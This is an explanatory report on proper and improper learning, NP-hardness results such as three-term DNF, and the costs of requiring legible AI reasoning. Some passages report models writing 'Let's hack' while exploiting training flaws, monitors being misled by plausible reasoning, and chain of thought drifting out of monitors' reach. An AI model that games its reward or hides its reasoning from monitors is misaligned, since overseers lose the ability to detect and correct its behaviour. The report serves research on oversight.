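# Proper and Improper Learning, and the Cost of Requiring Legible AI Reasoning

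## What proper learning, improper learning and legible reasoning are

Computational learning theory is the branch of computer science that studies what machines can learn from examples and how much data and computation they need. In that field, a proper learner must give its answer in a prescribed form, while an improper learner may use any form that predicts well. Prescribing the form can turn a problem that computers solve quickly into one that no known method solves in reasonable time, even though the thing to be learned is the same. People who want AI reasoning to be legible, meaning that a person can read it, are also prescribing a form. The subject of this report is whether that requirement creates a similar difficulty.

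### Learning a loan rule from examples

Suppose a bank approves loans by a fixed rule, and an outsider wants to recover that rule from past decisions. The bank records twenty yes-or-no facts about each applicant, such as whether they have a job, own a home or missed a payment last year. It approves anyone who meets every condition on a checklist, for example "has a job and did not miss a payment". The checklist can require each fact, forbid it or ignore it, so there are 3^20 possible checklists, about 3.5 billion. The outsider sees a random sample of applicants and the bank's decision on each.

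The standard definition of success here is PAC learning, short for "probably approximately correct", which Leslie Valiant proposed in 1984. *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (Servedio, 2025) surveys the work that followed. The learner is given an error tolerance ε and a failure probability δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, it must output a rule that is wrong on at most a fraction ε of new applicants from the same population. This must hold for every possible population and every checklist the bank might be using. The guarantee is "probably" because the sample may be unlucky, and "approximately" because some kinds of applicant are so rare that the sample contains none of them.

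A hypothesis class, H, is the set of candidate predictors, written in a given form, from which the learner may choose its answer. Here, H is the set of 3.5 billion checklists. Sample size is the number of examples the learner uses, and running time is the number of computing steps it takes.

A short argument shows how many examples are enough. If a checklist is wrong on more than a fraction ε of applicants, the chance that it agrees with the bank on m random applicants is at most (1 − ε)^m, which is smaller than e^(−εm). Summed over the whole class, the chance that any such bad checklist survives the sample is at most |H|e^(−εm). That figure falls to δ or below once

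m ≥ (1/ε)(ln |H| + ln(1/δ)).

For a 5% error tolerance and a 1% failure probability, the formula gives 532 past decisions. Hundreds of examples are enough for billions of candidates because the number required grows with the logarithm of the class's size.

The learner must still find a checklist that fits those 532 decisions. It could try all 3.5 billion, but that number triples with every further fact the bank records. Servedio describes a much faster method. The learner starts with a checklist of all forty conditions (each fact required, and each fact forbidden), which no applicant could satisfy. It then goes through the approved applicants and strikes out every condition that one of them fails. If the bank approved somebody who rents, for example, "owns a home" cannot be on the bank's checklist. The remaining checklist fits the whole sample. Approved applicants pass it because every condition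 they failed is gone, and rejected applicants fail it because each of them fails one of the bank's real conditions, which are never struck out. This takes at most 532 × 40 checks, or about 21,000.

### Proper and improper learners

The striking-out method is a proper learner because both the target and the output are checklists. A proper learner must output a member of the class that the target is assumed to belong to, while an improper learner may output any predictor that a computer can evaluate efficiently.

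Requiring a proper learner doesn't make it harder to learn checklists or short chains of "if this, decide that, otherwise go on" rules, for which Servedio describes a fast proper learner. The requirement starts to matter when the bank's rule is slightly more complex, such as approving anyone who passes at least one of three checklists. A fast learner exists for this rule if it may write its answer in a different logical form. But under a standard assumption, a proof from the 1980s rules out any fast method that is guaranteed to produce three checklists.

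Learning has form-dependent hardness (called "representation-dependent" in the literature) if it is provably intractable when the answer must take a certain form, and form-independent hardness if it is provably intractable whatever form the answer takes. The distinction matters when estimating how much harder a legibility requirement makes learning, because a problem that is hard in every form would have been hard without the requirement.

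### Why "polynomial time" and "NP-hard" matter

An algorithm is "fast" here if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. With 100 facts per applicant, an algorithm that takes n³ steps needs a million of them, which take a thousandth of a second on a machine doing a billion steps a second. An algorithm that takes 2^n steps would need about 40 trillion years on the same machine. A larger training budget doesn't fix this, because doubling the hardware lets the algorithm handle only one more fact per applicant in the same time.

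NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time, whether or not it can find them that quickly. A completed Sudoku grid, for example, takes seconds to check but may take far longer to find (Basu and Sabin, *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets too dangerous*, 2026). A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in NP. Colouring a map with three colours so that no neighbours match is NP-hard. In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity blog, 2026), the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow counts tens of thousands of such problems and says that either all of them have efficient algorithms or none do.

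Whether any NP-complete problem has a polynomial-time algorithm is the P versus NP question, which was still open in December 2026. Most computer scientists believe that P ≠ NP. In November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of VP ≠ VNP, which Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, calls a central algebraic analogue of that conjecture, but proving VP ≠ VNP does not settle whether P ≠ NP. Servedio points out that if P equalled NP, every reasonable class would have a polynomial-time proper learner, so the hardness results in this area all assume P ≠ NP or something stronger.

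An NP-hardness result rules out only a method that is fast and succeeds on every instance. A bank has one population of applicants, which may be nothing like the hard cases constructed in the proofs, and Fortnow notes that P ≠ NP could hold even if neural networks work well on the problems people care about. But unless the data happen to be easy, a developer will have to give something up, perhaps by accepting a weaker guarantee or a larger answer.

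### Three readable forms

Most demands for legible AI concern one of three forms. The oldest is the rule set or decision tree. A rule set is a collection of if-then statements. A decision tree has one question at each branching point ("missed a payment?") and a decision at the end of each path. The classical theorems apply directly to forms like these.

The most widely used form of legible reasoning is chain of thought, the text a language model writes before its final answer. The predictor is still a neural network with billions of parameters, but a person reads the text, which the model writes anew for each question.

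Sparse circuits are an attempt to make the network itself readable. In an ordinary network, each unit connects to many others, and nobody can tell what a given unit is for by inspecting it. A sparse circuit is a small set of units and connections that accounts for some behaviour and that a person can trace. A developer can search for one in a finished network, or train a network with most of its connections held at zero. Both methods work only if the behaviour has a compact mechanism. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) call this property localizability and observe that a real computation can lack it, because the network may spread the computation over many parts.

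### Legibility, faithfulness and monitorability

Legibility is how well a person can follow a piece of reasoning. Faithfulness is how closely the stated reasoning matches the computation that produced the answer. Monitorability is how accurately an observer can use a model's outputs to predict a specific property of its behaviour, such as whether it is cheating on a test. A chain of thought can easily be legible without being faithful, or faithful without being legible. This rarely happens with a decision tree that makes the decisions itself, because the text a person reads is the procedure the machine follows.

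Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, score legibility from 0 to 4. A text can get full marks for legibility even if it is confused, mistaken or uninformative about the final answer. They score coverage separately, based on whether the text contains all the steps a reader would need to reach the same answer. A complete derivation in a foreign language would get full marks for coverage and zero for legibility. Using a language model as the judge, they found legibility between 97% and 100% and coverage between 95% and 99% in five models from 2025. These scores come only from hard problems that the models got right, and they do not measure faithfulness. Emmons and colleagues hold that nobody can measure faithfulness directly until someone can fully interpret a network's internal computation.

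Legible reasoning can also mislead a monitor. Li and colleagues asked models to find security flaws in computer code, then gave a jury of three language models the code, the reasoning, the final answer and the reference answer. One model had argued that a hidden null character would make a program reserve too little memory. The argument was clearly written but wrong, because every function involved stops at the same null character. All three jurors accepted it. Across the whole test of that model, the jury's verdicts were right 42% of the time, while always answering "correct" would have been right 53% of the time. The same experiment gives some evidence that the written reasoning was connected to the model's computation. Suppressing an internal signal associated with naming a flaw changed the model's verdict in 15 of 59 cases, while suppressing random signals changed it in 5 to 11. The difference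 is modest, but it is enough to show why a monitor's failure is poor evidence that the reasoning was unfaithful.

Their other experiment had the opposite result. A monitor correctly identified when a hint from a supposed authority had changed a model's answer, while seven analyses of the network's internals failed to isolate a compact mechanism behind the change. But a rule that used only the final answers did just as well as the monitor, so the experiment doesn't show that the reasoning text helped.

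### Who asks for legible reasoning

The best-known request for legible reasoning comes from *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper whose 41 authors include researchers at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute. It starts from the premise that many risks from advanced AI agents stem from opacity. A developer who can read a model's reasoning can run an automated monitor over it and block or review actions that look harmful. This has already worked in some cases where models exploiting a flaw in their training wrote "Let's hack" in their reasoning.

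Korbak and colleagues give two reasons why the text might be informative. The first is that models may have a habit of thinking out loud, which future training could remove. The second, stronger reason is that some reasoning has to be written out. In a transformer, the network design behind nearly all leading language models, information moves upward through a fixed number of layers and can get from a late layer back to an early one only through the text the model has written. A long enough series of dependent steps must therefore pass through the chain of thought, which acts as working memory. The architecture does not force that text to be in readable English, so the argument also relies on the habits models acquire from training on human writing. Korbak and colleagues concede that incriminating steps could stay hidden even when some reasoning has to appear.

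The paper's subtitle calls the opportunity "new and fragile", and the paper describes several ways to lose it. Training that rewards only correct final answers gives the model no incentive to write readable reasoning, so more of this training may let the text drift away from English. Rewarding the reasoning directly, for example for being short or inoffensive, may make it a less accurate record of how the model decides. Training the final answer to be polished can also change the reasoning indirectly, because the same weights produce both. New architectures may also compute several steps in the network's internal numbers without writing them out, which is known as latent reasoning.

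The paper asks fairly little of developers. It asks them to measure monitorability, publish the results and weigh them in decisions about training and release, for instance by going back to an earlier version of a model if its reasoning has become harder to monitor. It accepts a small loss of monitorability in exchange for a large gain in alignment. It doesn't estimate how much developers would give up by keeping the reasoning readable. They give up almost nothing as long as the best-performing models write readable reasoning anyway, but that changes if they have to turn down an unreadable alternative that performs better or is cheaper to run.

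### The currencies of cost

Requiring an answer in a particular form can have at least five drawbacks. The learner may need more computing time to find an answer in that form, which is the drawback that NP-hardness results are about. It may need more examples, such as past loan decisions or worked solutions that somebody has to write. The answer may have the required form but be too large to read, like a decision tree with a million branches. It may be less accurate, if no readable rule of tolerable size fits the data well. Finally, the system may need more compute for each question after training. OpenAI calls the extra compute needed to get the same capability from a more monitorable model the "monitorability tax".

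*From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) describes improper learning as a way of replacing a computational barrier with a need for more data. The bank with three checklists shows how large this trade-off can be. With twenty facts, there are at most 3^60 ways to choose three checklists, and the formula above gives about 1,400 examples as sufficient. The fast improper learner works instead with combinations of 9,920 small either-or conditions, a class of 2^9,920 candidates, for which the same formula gives about 138,000. The true needs may be lower in both cases. By these figures, the readable form needs nearly a hundred times fewer examples but more search time. So for each of the three readable forms, we need to ask whether restricting an AI system to that form increases the resources it needs, which ones, and by how much.

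## Stating a legibility demand as a restriction on what the learner may output

A demand such as "the bank's model must be understandable" has no definite effect on learning, because it doesn't specify which models the bank may use. People also disagree about what makes a model interpretable. *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts* (Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy, 2020) avoids this disagreement by studying the act of enforcing interpretability, whichever definition is used. If H is the set of predictors that a learner could otherwise choose from, and H_I is the subset that the intended readers would accept, then enforcing interpretability means making the learner choose from H_I.

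The members of H are predictors as written down, so two of them can make identical decisions while only one belongs to H_I. For example, a three-condition checklist may qualify while a neural network that computes the same checklist does not. The demand therefore restricts the form of the predictor, as in proper learning. But proper learning also assumes that the true rule belongs to the permitted class, and a bank that insists on short rules has no guarantee of this. If some short rule would reproduce the true rule's decisions, the hardness results for proper learning apply directly. If no short rule would, the bank also loses accuracy, no matter how long it searches.

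### Effects on accuracy and search

Dziugaite and colleagues identify three kinds of error that the restriction can change. Approximation error is the error rate of the best predictor in the permitted class, which cannot fall when the class shrinks. Estimation error is the extra error from choosing a predictor using a limited sample. A smaller class often reduces it because there are fewer ways to fit chance patterns in the sample. Optimisation error arises when the learner lacks the computing power to find the best fit to its training data.

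Suppose the best predictor of any form is wrong on 4% of loan applicants and the best short list of rules is wrong on 6%. With a few hundred past decisions to learn from, overfitting might add five percentage points to the error of an unrestricted learner and one point to the error of a learner that must output a short list of rules. The restricted learner would then do better, with 7% error against 9%. With a million decisions, overfitting would add almost nothing to either error, and the restricted learner would do worse by about two points. Dziugaite and colleagues use this reasoning to explain why some studies find a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability and others don't.

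The hardness theorems concern optimisation error. For the bank with three checklists, the approximation error is zero because the bank's own rule has the required form, so the only difficulty is finding it.

### What a demand has to specify

A rule might require loan decisions to follow a decision tree. If each applicant is described by twenty yes-or-no facts, there are 2^20 possible kinds of applicant, about a million, and a tree with one path for each can reproduce any set of decisions. The rule therefore rules out no set of decisions unless it also limits the tree's size. A strictly proper learner must output an answer of the required form that is as small as the smallest correct one, while a weakly proper learner may output a larger one. A tree that people intend to read needs a fairly tight size limit, and small trees are harder to find.

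A demand precise enough to compare with a theorem might allow at most ten if-then rules, applied in order, each testing at most three facts, with a default decision at the end. There are 9,920 possible conditions of that size and two possible decisions for each, so there are at most 2 × 19,840^10 such lists. If one of these lists is the bank's rule, then by the sample-size formula about 2,100 past decisions are enough for a 5% error tolerance and a 1% failure probability.

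To measure what a legibility demand sacrifices, we have to compare the restricted learner with an unrestricted one. For the bank, this means comparing the ten-rule list with what it could have had without that restriction. As Zhao warns, a proof that proper learning is hard does not automatically show that improper learning is hard.

The learner's access matters as well. An outsider sees only a random sample of the bank's decisions, but a developer who wants to convert a trained model into a tree can ask the model about invented applicants and inspect its weights. Boix-Adserà (2024), in *Towards a theory of model distillation*, defines a version of PAC learning for this situation, in which the learner receives the whole source model along with random inputs. Write d for the number of yes-or-no facts and s for the size of the tree:

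- From random examples alone, the best guarantee Boix-Adserà cites takes d^O(log s) steps, and the resulting tree may be far larger than s.
- With queries to the model, and with every combination of facts equally likely, an earlier method takes roughly d² · s^O(log log s) steps.
- With the weights, Boix-Adserà's method takes polynomial time on the same kind of inputs and returns a tree of size s.

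The last result also requires that the network implicitly compute a small tree whose intermediate steps can be recovered as weighted sums of the network's internal numbers. Boix-Adserà extracted trees from networks trained to learn a decision tree, but notes that many networks compute functions that no small tree can match.

Access also changes the number of examples needed. Boix-Adserà proves that if conversion to any desired accuracy is possible in principle, on the order of ln(1/δ)/ε examples are enough, however large the two classes are. At the bank's tolerances, this is 92, ignoring a constant factor. The proof does not give a fast algorithm, so the search may still take a lot of computation.

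The table extends Dziugaite and colleagues' approach to four demands, adding what the learner has to work with.

| Demand | Permitted class | Unrestricted rival | Learner's access | Cap on size | Cost that would rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train a rule list directly | Lists with at most k short rules | Any predictor that a computer can evaluate efficiently | Random labelled examples | Yes, on rules and conditions | Search time; error if no short list fits |
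| Convert a trained model into a small tree | Trees with at most s leaves | The trained model itself | Random inputs, with queries to the model or its weights | Yes, on leaves or depth | Search time; disagreement with the model |
| Make a model reason in readable text | Networks that write readable text on nearly every input | A network free to write unreadable text or reason internally | Questions with answers, sometimes with worked steps | Perhaps on text length, but not on the network's complexity | Worked examples; training compute; compute per question |
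| Train a network with sparse weights | Networks with at most L nonzero weights | An ordinary dense network | Ordinary training data | Yes, on nonzero weights | Training and running compute; error |

### Where the restriction applies exactly

For a rule list, the legibility demand is exactly a restriction on the learner's output, because the list a person reads is also the procedure that makes the decisions. Anyone can check whether the list has ten rules or fewer, and a reader who understands it can work out how it will treat any future applicant. So if a theorem rules out fast learners that must output such lists, no fast learner can meet the demand.

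A small tree also fits exactly if it replaces the model it came from. If the model still makes the decisions and the tree only explains them, the permitted class becomes the set of models that some small tree approximates well. Dziugaite and colleagues also allow for this version, but it gives the reader less information. A tree that agrees with the model on 95% of applicants predicts the wrong decision for one in twenty, and the reader can't tell which ones from the tree alone.

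Whether a suitable tree exists depends on the target and on the questions allowed in the tree. *A Theory of Interpretable Approximations* (2024) proves that, for a fixed target and a sufficiently simple family of questions, there are only three possibilities. In the first, trees built from those questions cannot approximate the target to every desired accuracy. In the second, they can, but the accuracy alone does not bound the depth they need. In the third, one fixed depth is enough for every accuracy and every population, though a tree of that depth could still be too large for a person to read.

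A program can check exactly whether a network is sparse by counting its nonzero weights, but sparsity is only a proxy for readability. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) enforced sparsity by setting all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero after every training step. They tightened the limit during training until, in their sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. Understanding the trained networks takes more work than counting their weights. Gao and colleagues chose three circuits for their apparent simplicity and still spent about a researcher-day on each.

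### Why chain of thought fits only loosely

Dziugaite and colleagues exclude legibility demands that a reader can only check one prediction at a time. A demand for readable chain of thought is one of these, because the network writes a new text for each question. Someone who has read a thousand of these texts still can't tell what the network will write, or decide, on the next question.

*A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought* (2025) formalizes the process. The learner must find a next-token generator f, a function that takes a string of tokens (words or parts of words) and returns one more. The model starts with a question x and applies f T times, appending each new token to the string. The T new tokens are the chain of thought, and the last one is the answer. The definition does not require f itself to be readable.

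*Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* (2026) explains that each class of generators gives rise to two further classes, one recording the full chain and the other only the final token. A legibility demand matches neither, because it would accept any of the many readable derivations that lead to the right answer. A learner judged on the final token may write gibberish before it, while one judged on the full chain has to reproduce one particular text. Under the error measure in *Optimal Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Learning via Bagging* (2026), a single incorrect token makes the whole output wrong. Theorems about either class therefore need care when used to estimate how much harder a legibility demand makes learning.

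A generator can also satisfy the demand without making its reasoning any more visible. For any predictor g that the network can compute in one step, a generator can first write "After considering the applicant's record, the decision is", then compute g from the original question and write the result. The text is readable for every applicant, and the decisions are exactly those of g. If the network can represent such generators, a requirement on the text alone excludes no predictor that the network can compute in one step and adds no approximation error.

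This trick fails when the problem needs more consecutive steps than the network can carry out before writing a token. The network then has to do some of the computation in its text, as Korbak and colleagues argued. In other cases, the demand must also require faithfulness to rule out decorative text, and checking faithfulness means testing the network as well as reading its text.

### Imitative generalisation

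Imitative generalisation is an alignment proposal to search directly for readable instructions. Christiano (2020) introduced the idea in *Learning the prior*, and Barnes (2021) explains a simplified version in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA 'Learning the Prior')*. The aim is to let people benefit from a dataset too large for them to study, without relying on whatever rule a neural network extracts from it.

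Barnes's example is a set of labelled dog photographs in which every husky stands on snow, and a second, unlabelled set that includes huskies on grass. A network trained on the first set may learn that white pixels in the lower half of a picture indicate a husky. This rule fits the training photographs perfectly but fails for huskies on grass. People would find the rule absurd and think it far more likely that "husky" refers to a large, fluffy, wolf-like dog, even if they had never heard of the breed.

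The method searches for written instructions, z, that people find plausible and that help them label the known photographs correctly. If D is the labelled set, x a photograph and y its label, the chosen instructions z* maximise

log P_prior(z) + Σ_(x,y)∈D log P_H(y | x, z).

P_prior(z) is the probability a person assigns to instructions z before seeing the data. P_H(y | x, z) is the probability a person following z assigns to label y for photograph x. Since nobody could ask people about every candidate z, one model learns to imitate how plausible people find z, and another learns to imitate how they label photographs when following z. Both models need fresh human judgements as the search moves to new candidates. At the end, people use z* to label a sample of the new photographs, and a network learns to imitate those labels so that it can label the rest.

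When the two husky rules fit the old photographs equally well, the prior decides between them. If people give the wolf-like description a probability of one in a thousand and the white-pixel rule one in a billion, the first term favours the description by ln(1,000,000), or about 13.8. With enough photographs, even a slightly better fit by the white-pixel rule would cancel this advantage. If that rule raised the typical probability of the correct label from 0.90 to 0.91, about 1,250 photographs would be enough. With a large dataset, the human prior therefore protects mainly against rules that fit no better than a sensible alternative.

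In the table's terms, the permitted class contains one predictor for each z, namely a person following the instructions in z. Barnes contrasts this with training a system to make predictions and attach explanations, with a penalty for explanations that sound suspicious. Those explanations need not match the system's actual reasoning. In imitative generalisation, people judge z partly by making predictions with it, so the search is for instructions that people can use to predict well. The proposal is therefore much closer to the rule list than to chain of thought, although the network that finally imitates the labels is as opaque as any other.

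Barnes and Christiano both acknowledge that their proposal could be hard to carry out. Barnes writes that "optimising z is hard" and that a search over long text has no gradient. In ordinary training, we can calculate how a small change to each weight would affect the error, but there is no comparable small change to a word. Christiano says that, to be competitive, the search should be nearly as easy as training an ordinary network on the same data, and concedes that it "might be much harder". Both suggest having people propose candidate instructions and training a model to imitate how those people explore.

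The instructions might also need to be enormous. Barnes doubts that text can efficiently convey everything a vision model knows, and suggests using a neural network with written annotations as z. A person could then rely on a circuit for "pointy ears" without reading a pixel-by-pixel account, but someone would still have to check that a circuit labelled "husky" wasn't detecting snow. In a later comment, Christiano expects a competitive z to be about as large as the network's parameters and to look a lot like its weights. If that is right, a cap that keeps z readable would reduce accuracy as well as making the search harder.

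Searching over text has since become much more practical. In *GEPA*, Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025) had a language model read records of its own attempts at a task, diagnose the failures, and propose revised instructions. Their program tested each revision and kept those that helped, maintaining a varied pool so the search wouldn't get stuck. Across six tasks, this beat a standard reinforcement learning method by 6% on average, with up to 35 times fewer attempts. Searching over text can therefore sometimes work well without a gradient. But these instructions guide a network that already holds most of the relevant knowledge, whereas Christiano wanted z to hold what the network had learned from the data.

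Biddulph and Carroll (2026), in *Prompt optimization makes misalignment legible*, applied the same method to tasks with exploitable scoring rules. They found that the instructions usually described the exploit in plain language, but in two of the three settings no instructions earned as much reward as reinforcement learning on the weights. They also found that the instructions may omit an exploit the model already uses without being told, so even clear instructions can be an incomplete account of the system's behaviour.

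*GEPA* has no term for human plausibility. *Human-like Few-Shot Learning via Bayesian Reasoning over Natural Language* (2023) comes closer by fitting a prior over natural-language concepts to human judgements. It generates a limited number of candidate concepts and reweights them according to the examples. This avoids searching every possible sentence, but it works only if a good candidate is among those generated.

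*Oversight of automated research via summarisation* tested how well a weaker model could use what a stronger model had learned. The strong model inferred the grammar of 48 invented languages and wrote summaries of up to 150 tokens for the weaker one. With 100 worked translations per language, the strong model translated new phrases with 99% accuracy. The weaker model reached 40% with the same translations and 43% with the best summaries, so the summaries helped it about as much as the raw data but left it far behind the strong model. Allowing longer summaries eventually made its translations worse, and the complete set of true rules helped less than the best summary. Much of the gap seems to come from the weaker model's limited ability to apply rules, which a search for better instructions can only partly overcome.

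### The argument from many good models

There is also reason to expect that requiring legibility would reduce performance only slightly. Many different models often perform about equally well on the same data, so some good models may also be readable, and a developer could steer training towards those. Dziugaite and colleagues point to work by Lesia Semenova and Cynthia Rudin on identifying when simpler but accurate models exist. When they do, restricting the learner to simpler models barely raises approximation error, and the reduction in estimation error may more than offset the increase.

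The argument depends on whether good predictors are as common among checklists as among predictors in general. If one in a million performed well in both groups, the 3.5 billion checklists in the bank example would include about 3,500 good ones, and a learner drawing checklists at random would need about a million attempts on average to find one. But readable predictors are not a random sample of all predictors, so we cannot infer how many good checklists there are from the number of good networks. Millions of different networks might recognise a husky, for example, while no checklist of twenty pixel values comes close.

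Even when a good readable predictor exists, it may be hard to find, as in the three-checklist problem. So the argument is strongest against the claim that readable models must be less accurate, and much weaker against the claim that they take longer to find. Repeatedly finding good readable models for a particular kind of data would be better evidence that the search is quick than the number of good models in the larger class.

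For neural networks, the evidence so far supports only part of the argument. When Gao and colleagues made networks of a fixed total size sparser, the circuits became simpler but the networks became less capable. Making the networks larger while keeping the number of nonzero weights constant improved both simplicity and capability. A developer can therefore recover some of the lost performance by using a larger network, but Gao and colleagues describe these models as "extremely inefficient to train and deploy". A later survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), reports that sparse training still takes substantially more compute than ordinary training and that it remains difficult to preserve interpretability beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

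## Working through a case where the required form makes learning hard

Suppose a bank approves anyone who passes at least one of three checklists. Logicians call this rule a three-term DNF (disjunctive normal form). Each term is a checklist of conditions joined by AND, and the terms are joined by OR. In *Computational Limitations on Learning from Examples*, Pitt and Valiant (1988) proved that, under an assumption slightly stronger than P ≠ NP, no learner restricted to three checklists can learn such rules quickly.

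The proof turns a colouring problem into a set of loan decisions. A graph consists of points, called vertices, and edges that each join two vertices. The 3-colouring problem is to decide whether we can give every vertex one of three colours so that no edge joins two vertices of the same colour. Colouring a map is a special case, with a vertex for each country and an edge for each shared border.

### Turning a graph into loan decisions

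Pitt and Valiant worked with a more general colouring problem, but Servedio sketches a simpler version that is enough for three checklists. Give each of the n vertices its own yes-or-no fact about loan applicants, and write an applicant as a string of n digits, with a 1 for each fact that is true of them and a 0 for each that isn't. Then invent the following past decisions:

- For each vertex i, the bank approved an applicant with a single 0, at position i.
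- For each edge between vertices i and j, the bank rejected an applicant with 0s at positions i and j and 1s everywhere else.

Three checklists can reproduce all these decisions if and only if the graph has a 3-colouring.

Suppose first that we have a colouring. For each colour, we write a checklist that requires the fact of every vertex that doesn't have that colour. If vertex i is red, the approved applicant who lacks only fact i passes the red checklist, because that checklist doesn't require fact i. A rejected applicant who lacks facts i and j could pass a colour's checklist only if i and j both had that colour. They have different colours because an edge joins them, so the applicant fails all three checklists.

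Now suppose three checklists fit the decisions. Every approved applicant passes at least one of them, so we can colour each vertex according to the first checklist that its applicant passes. If an edge joined two vertices i and j of the same colour, the applicant who lacks only i and the applicant who lacks only j would both pass the same checklist. That checklist can't require fact j, because the second applicant lacks it, and it can't forbid fact j, because the first applicant has it, so it must ignore fact j. The rejected applicant for this edge differs from the first applicant only in fact j and would therefore pass too, which contradicts the assumption that the checklists fit the decisions. So the colouring is valid.

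### A graph that works and one that doesn't

In a triangle, every pair of vertices shares an edge. The bank approved 011, 101 and 110, and rejected 001, 010 and 100. If each vertex has its own colour, the three checklists are "x₂ and x₃", "x₁ and x₃" and "x₁ and x₂", where x₁ means the first fact is true. An applicant passes at least one checklist exactly when at least two of the three facts are true, which matches all six decisions.

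With four vertices and an edge between every pair, the bank approved 0111, 1011, 1101 and 1110, and rejected the six applicants who have exactly two facts. There are only three checklists, so two of the four approved applicants must pass the same one. Suppose they are 0111 and 1011. Their checklist can neither require nor forbid the first fact or the second, so it also accepts 0011, whom the bank rejected. The same problem arises for any two approved applicants, because every pair of vertices has an edge, so no three checklists fit all ten decisions.

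A different kind of rule fits them at once. It has six requirements, one for each pair of facts, and an applicant must meet all of them:

(x₁ or x₂), (x₁ or x₃), (x₁ or x₄), (x₂ or x₃), (x₂ or x₄), (x₃ or x₄).

An approved applicant lacks only one fact and so has at least one from every pair. A rejected applicant lacks both facts in some pair and so fails the requirement for that pair. The same method works for any graph, with one requirement per edge, and takes almost no computation. These requirements fit the examples whether or not the graph has a 3-colouring, so finding them doesn't solve the colouring problem. The learner has to solve that problem only if it must express its rule as three checklists.

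### From fitting the data to learning

A PAC learner sees random examples and may make some mistakes, so the proof needs one more step. It takes the population to be exactly the applicants described above, all equally likely, and sets the error tolerance just below one divided by their number. A rule that gets even one applicant wrong therefore exceeds the tolerance. The graph with four vertices gives ten applicants, so its tolerance is just below 10%.

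If the graph has a 3-colouring, a proper learner will probably output three checklists that fit every decision, and we can read the colouring off them. If it has none, no such checklists exist, so whatever the learner outputs will fail a quick check against the list of decisions. A fast proper learner would therefore give us a fast randomised method for 3-colouring, and for every other problem in NP, since each can be efficiently reduced to 3-colouring.

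Because the method is randomised, the result assumes NP ≠ RP. RP is the class of problems that a fast randomised algorithm can solve without ever wrongly answering "yes" and with a limited chance of wrongly answering "no". Even a proof of P ≠ NP would not settle whether fast randomised algorithms can solve NP-hard problems. Aaronson, quoted by Basu and Sabin, feels that such a proof "is not far".

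Pitt and Valiant point out that the proof covers only particular populations. In the population used here, no applicant lacks more than two facts, which is unlikely to be true at any real bank.

### Allowing more checklists or more mistakes

The problem stays hard even if the bank's outsider may use more checklists than the bank does. By the same argument, five checklists that fit the decisions would give a colouring with five colours, and *Sharper Gaussian Covers in the Bansal–Huang–Lee Coloring Framework* (2026) notes that finding one is NP-hard even for graphs that need only three. Pitt and Valiant had already proved that when a rule has k checklists, with k at least four, a learner allowed up to 2k − 3 faces the same difficulty. If the bank used ten checklists, for example, the problem would still be hard for an outsider allowed seventeen.

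*Hardness of Learning DNFs using Halfspaces* (Ghoshal and Saket, 2019) summarises later proofs that rule out fast learners that output any fixed number of checklists, even when the bank uses only two. The proofs apply even if the learner is only guaranteed to do slightly better than a coin flip, so tolerating 5% or even 45% error doesn't remove the difficulty.

These results do not rule out a fast learner whose answer grows with the number of facts. Pitt and Valiant considered this possibility in 1988 and observed that much larger formulas may be unsuitable "where comprehensibility by humans is relevant".

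### Rewriting the checklists as requirements

The way out is to rewrite the rule, an observation that Pitt and Valiant credit to R. Boppana. Suppose the bank approves anyone who has a job and has missed no payments, or who owns a home and has savings, or who has a guarantor. We can state the same rule as four requirements, all of which an applicant must meet:

- They have a job, own a home or have a guarantor.
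- They have a job, have savings or have a guarantor.
- They have missed no payments, own a home or have a guarantor.
- They have missed no payments, have savings or have a guarantor.

Each requirement contains one condition from each checklist, and there is a requirement for every such combination. Anyone who passes a checklist meets every requirement, because each requirement includes a condition from that checklist. Anyone who fails all three checklists has failed at least one condition on each, and so fails the requirement made up of one failed condition from each.

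This form, an AND of ORs, is called conjunctive normal form (CNF), and each OR is a clause. Every three-term DNF has an equivalent CNF with at most three conditions per clause. The learner can find one by the striking-out method, starting with every possible clause of up to three conditions instead of individual conditions.

With n facts there are 2n possible conditions, and so at most (2n)³ candidate clauses. For n = 100, this is 8 million, or about 1.3 million if the same clause in different orders is counted only once. By the sample-size formula, about 18 million past decisions are enough at the same tolerances as before. Checking every clause against every decision would take less than seven hours at a billion checks a second. A learner that searched for three checklists directly would need only about 6,700 decisions, but would have around 10^143 combinations to consider.

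The rewriting takes much more computation as the number of checklists grows. With k checklists, each clause needs up to k conditions, so a bank with ten checklists and 100 facts would have up to 10^23 candidate clauses. Servedio notes that, four decades after Valiant described this approach, nobody has found a method whose running time grows substantially more slowly for a fixed number of checklists.

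It also relies on the bank's decisions having no mistakes. If a clerk wrongly approves an applicant, the learner strikes out every clause that applicant fails, including clauses in the bank's rule. Mistakes are a problem for other methods too. According to Ghoshal and Saket, when a small fraction of the decisions may be wrong, it is NP-hard to find a CNF with short clauses that does noticeably better than chance, even if a single checklist explains nearly all the decisions.

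### Scorecards with simple weights

Pitt and Valiant's other classic example concerns halfspaces, which work like scorecards. Each fact has a weight, and the bank approves an applicant if the weights of the facts true of them add up to at least some threshold. In the simplest scorecards, every weight is 0 or 1, so the rule counts how many facts from a chosen set are true of the applicant. Pitt and Valiant illustrate this with a rule that identifies an elephant by checking for at least 5 of 12 features, such as a trunk and big ears.

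Such a rule is very easy to read, but a learner that must output one faces an NP-hard problem. The proof uses the problem of choosing some of n items so that at least B come from one main group and at most b come from each of several other groups.

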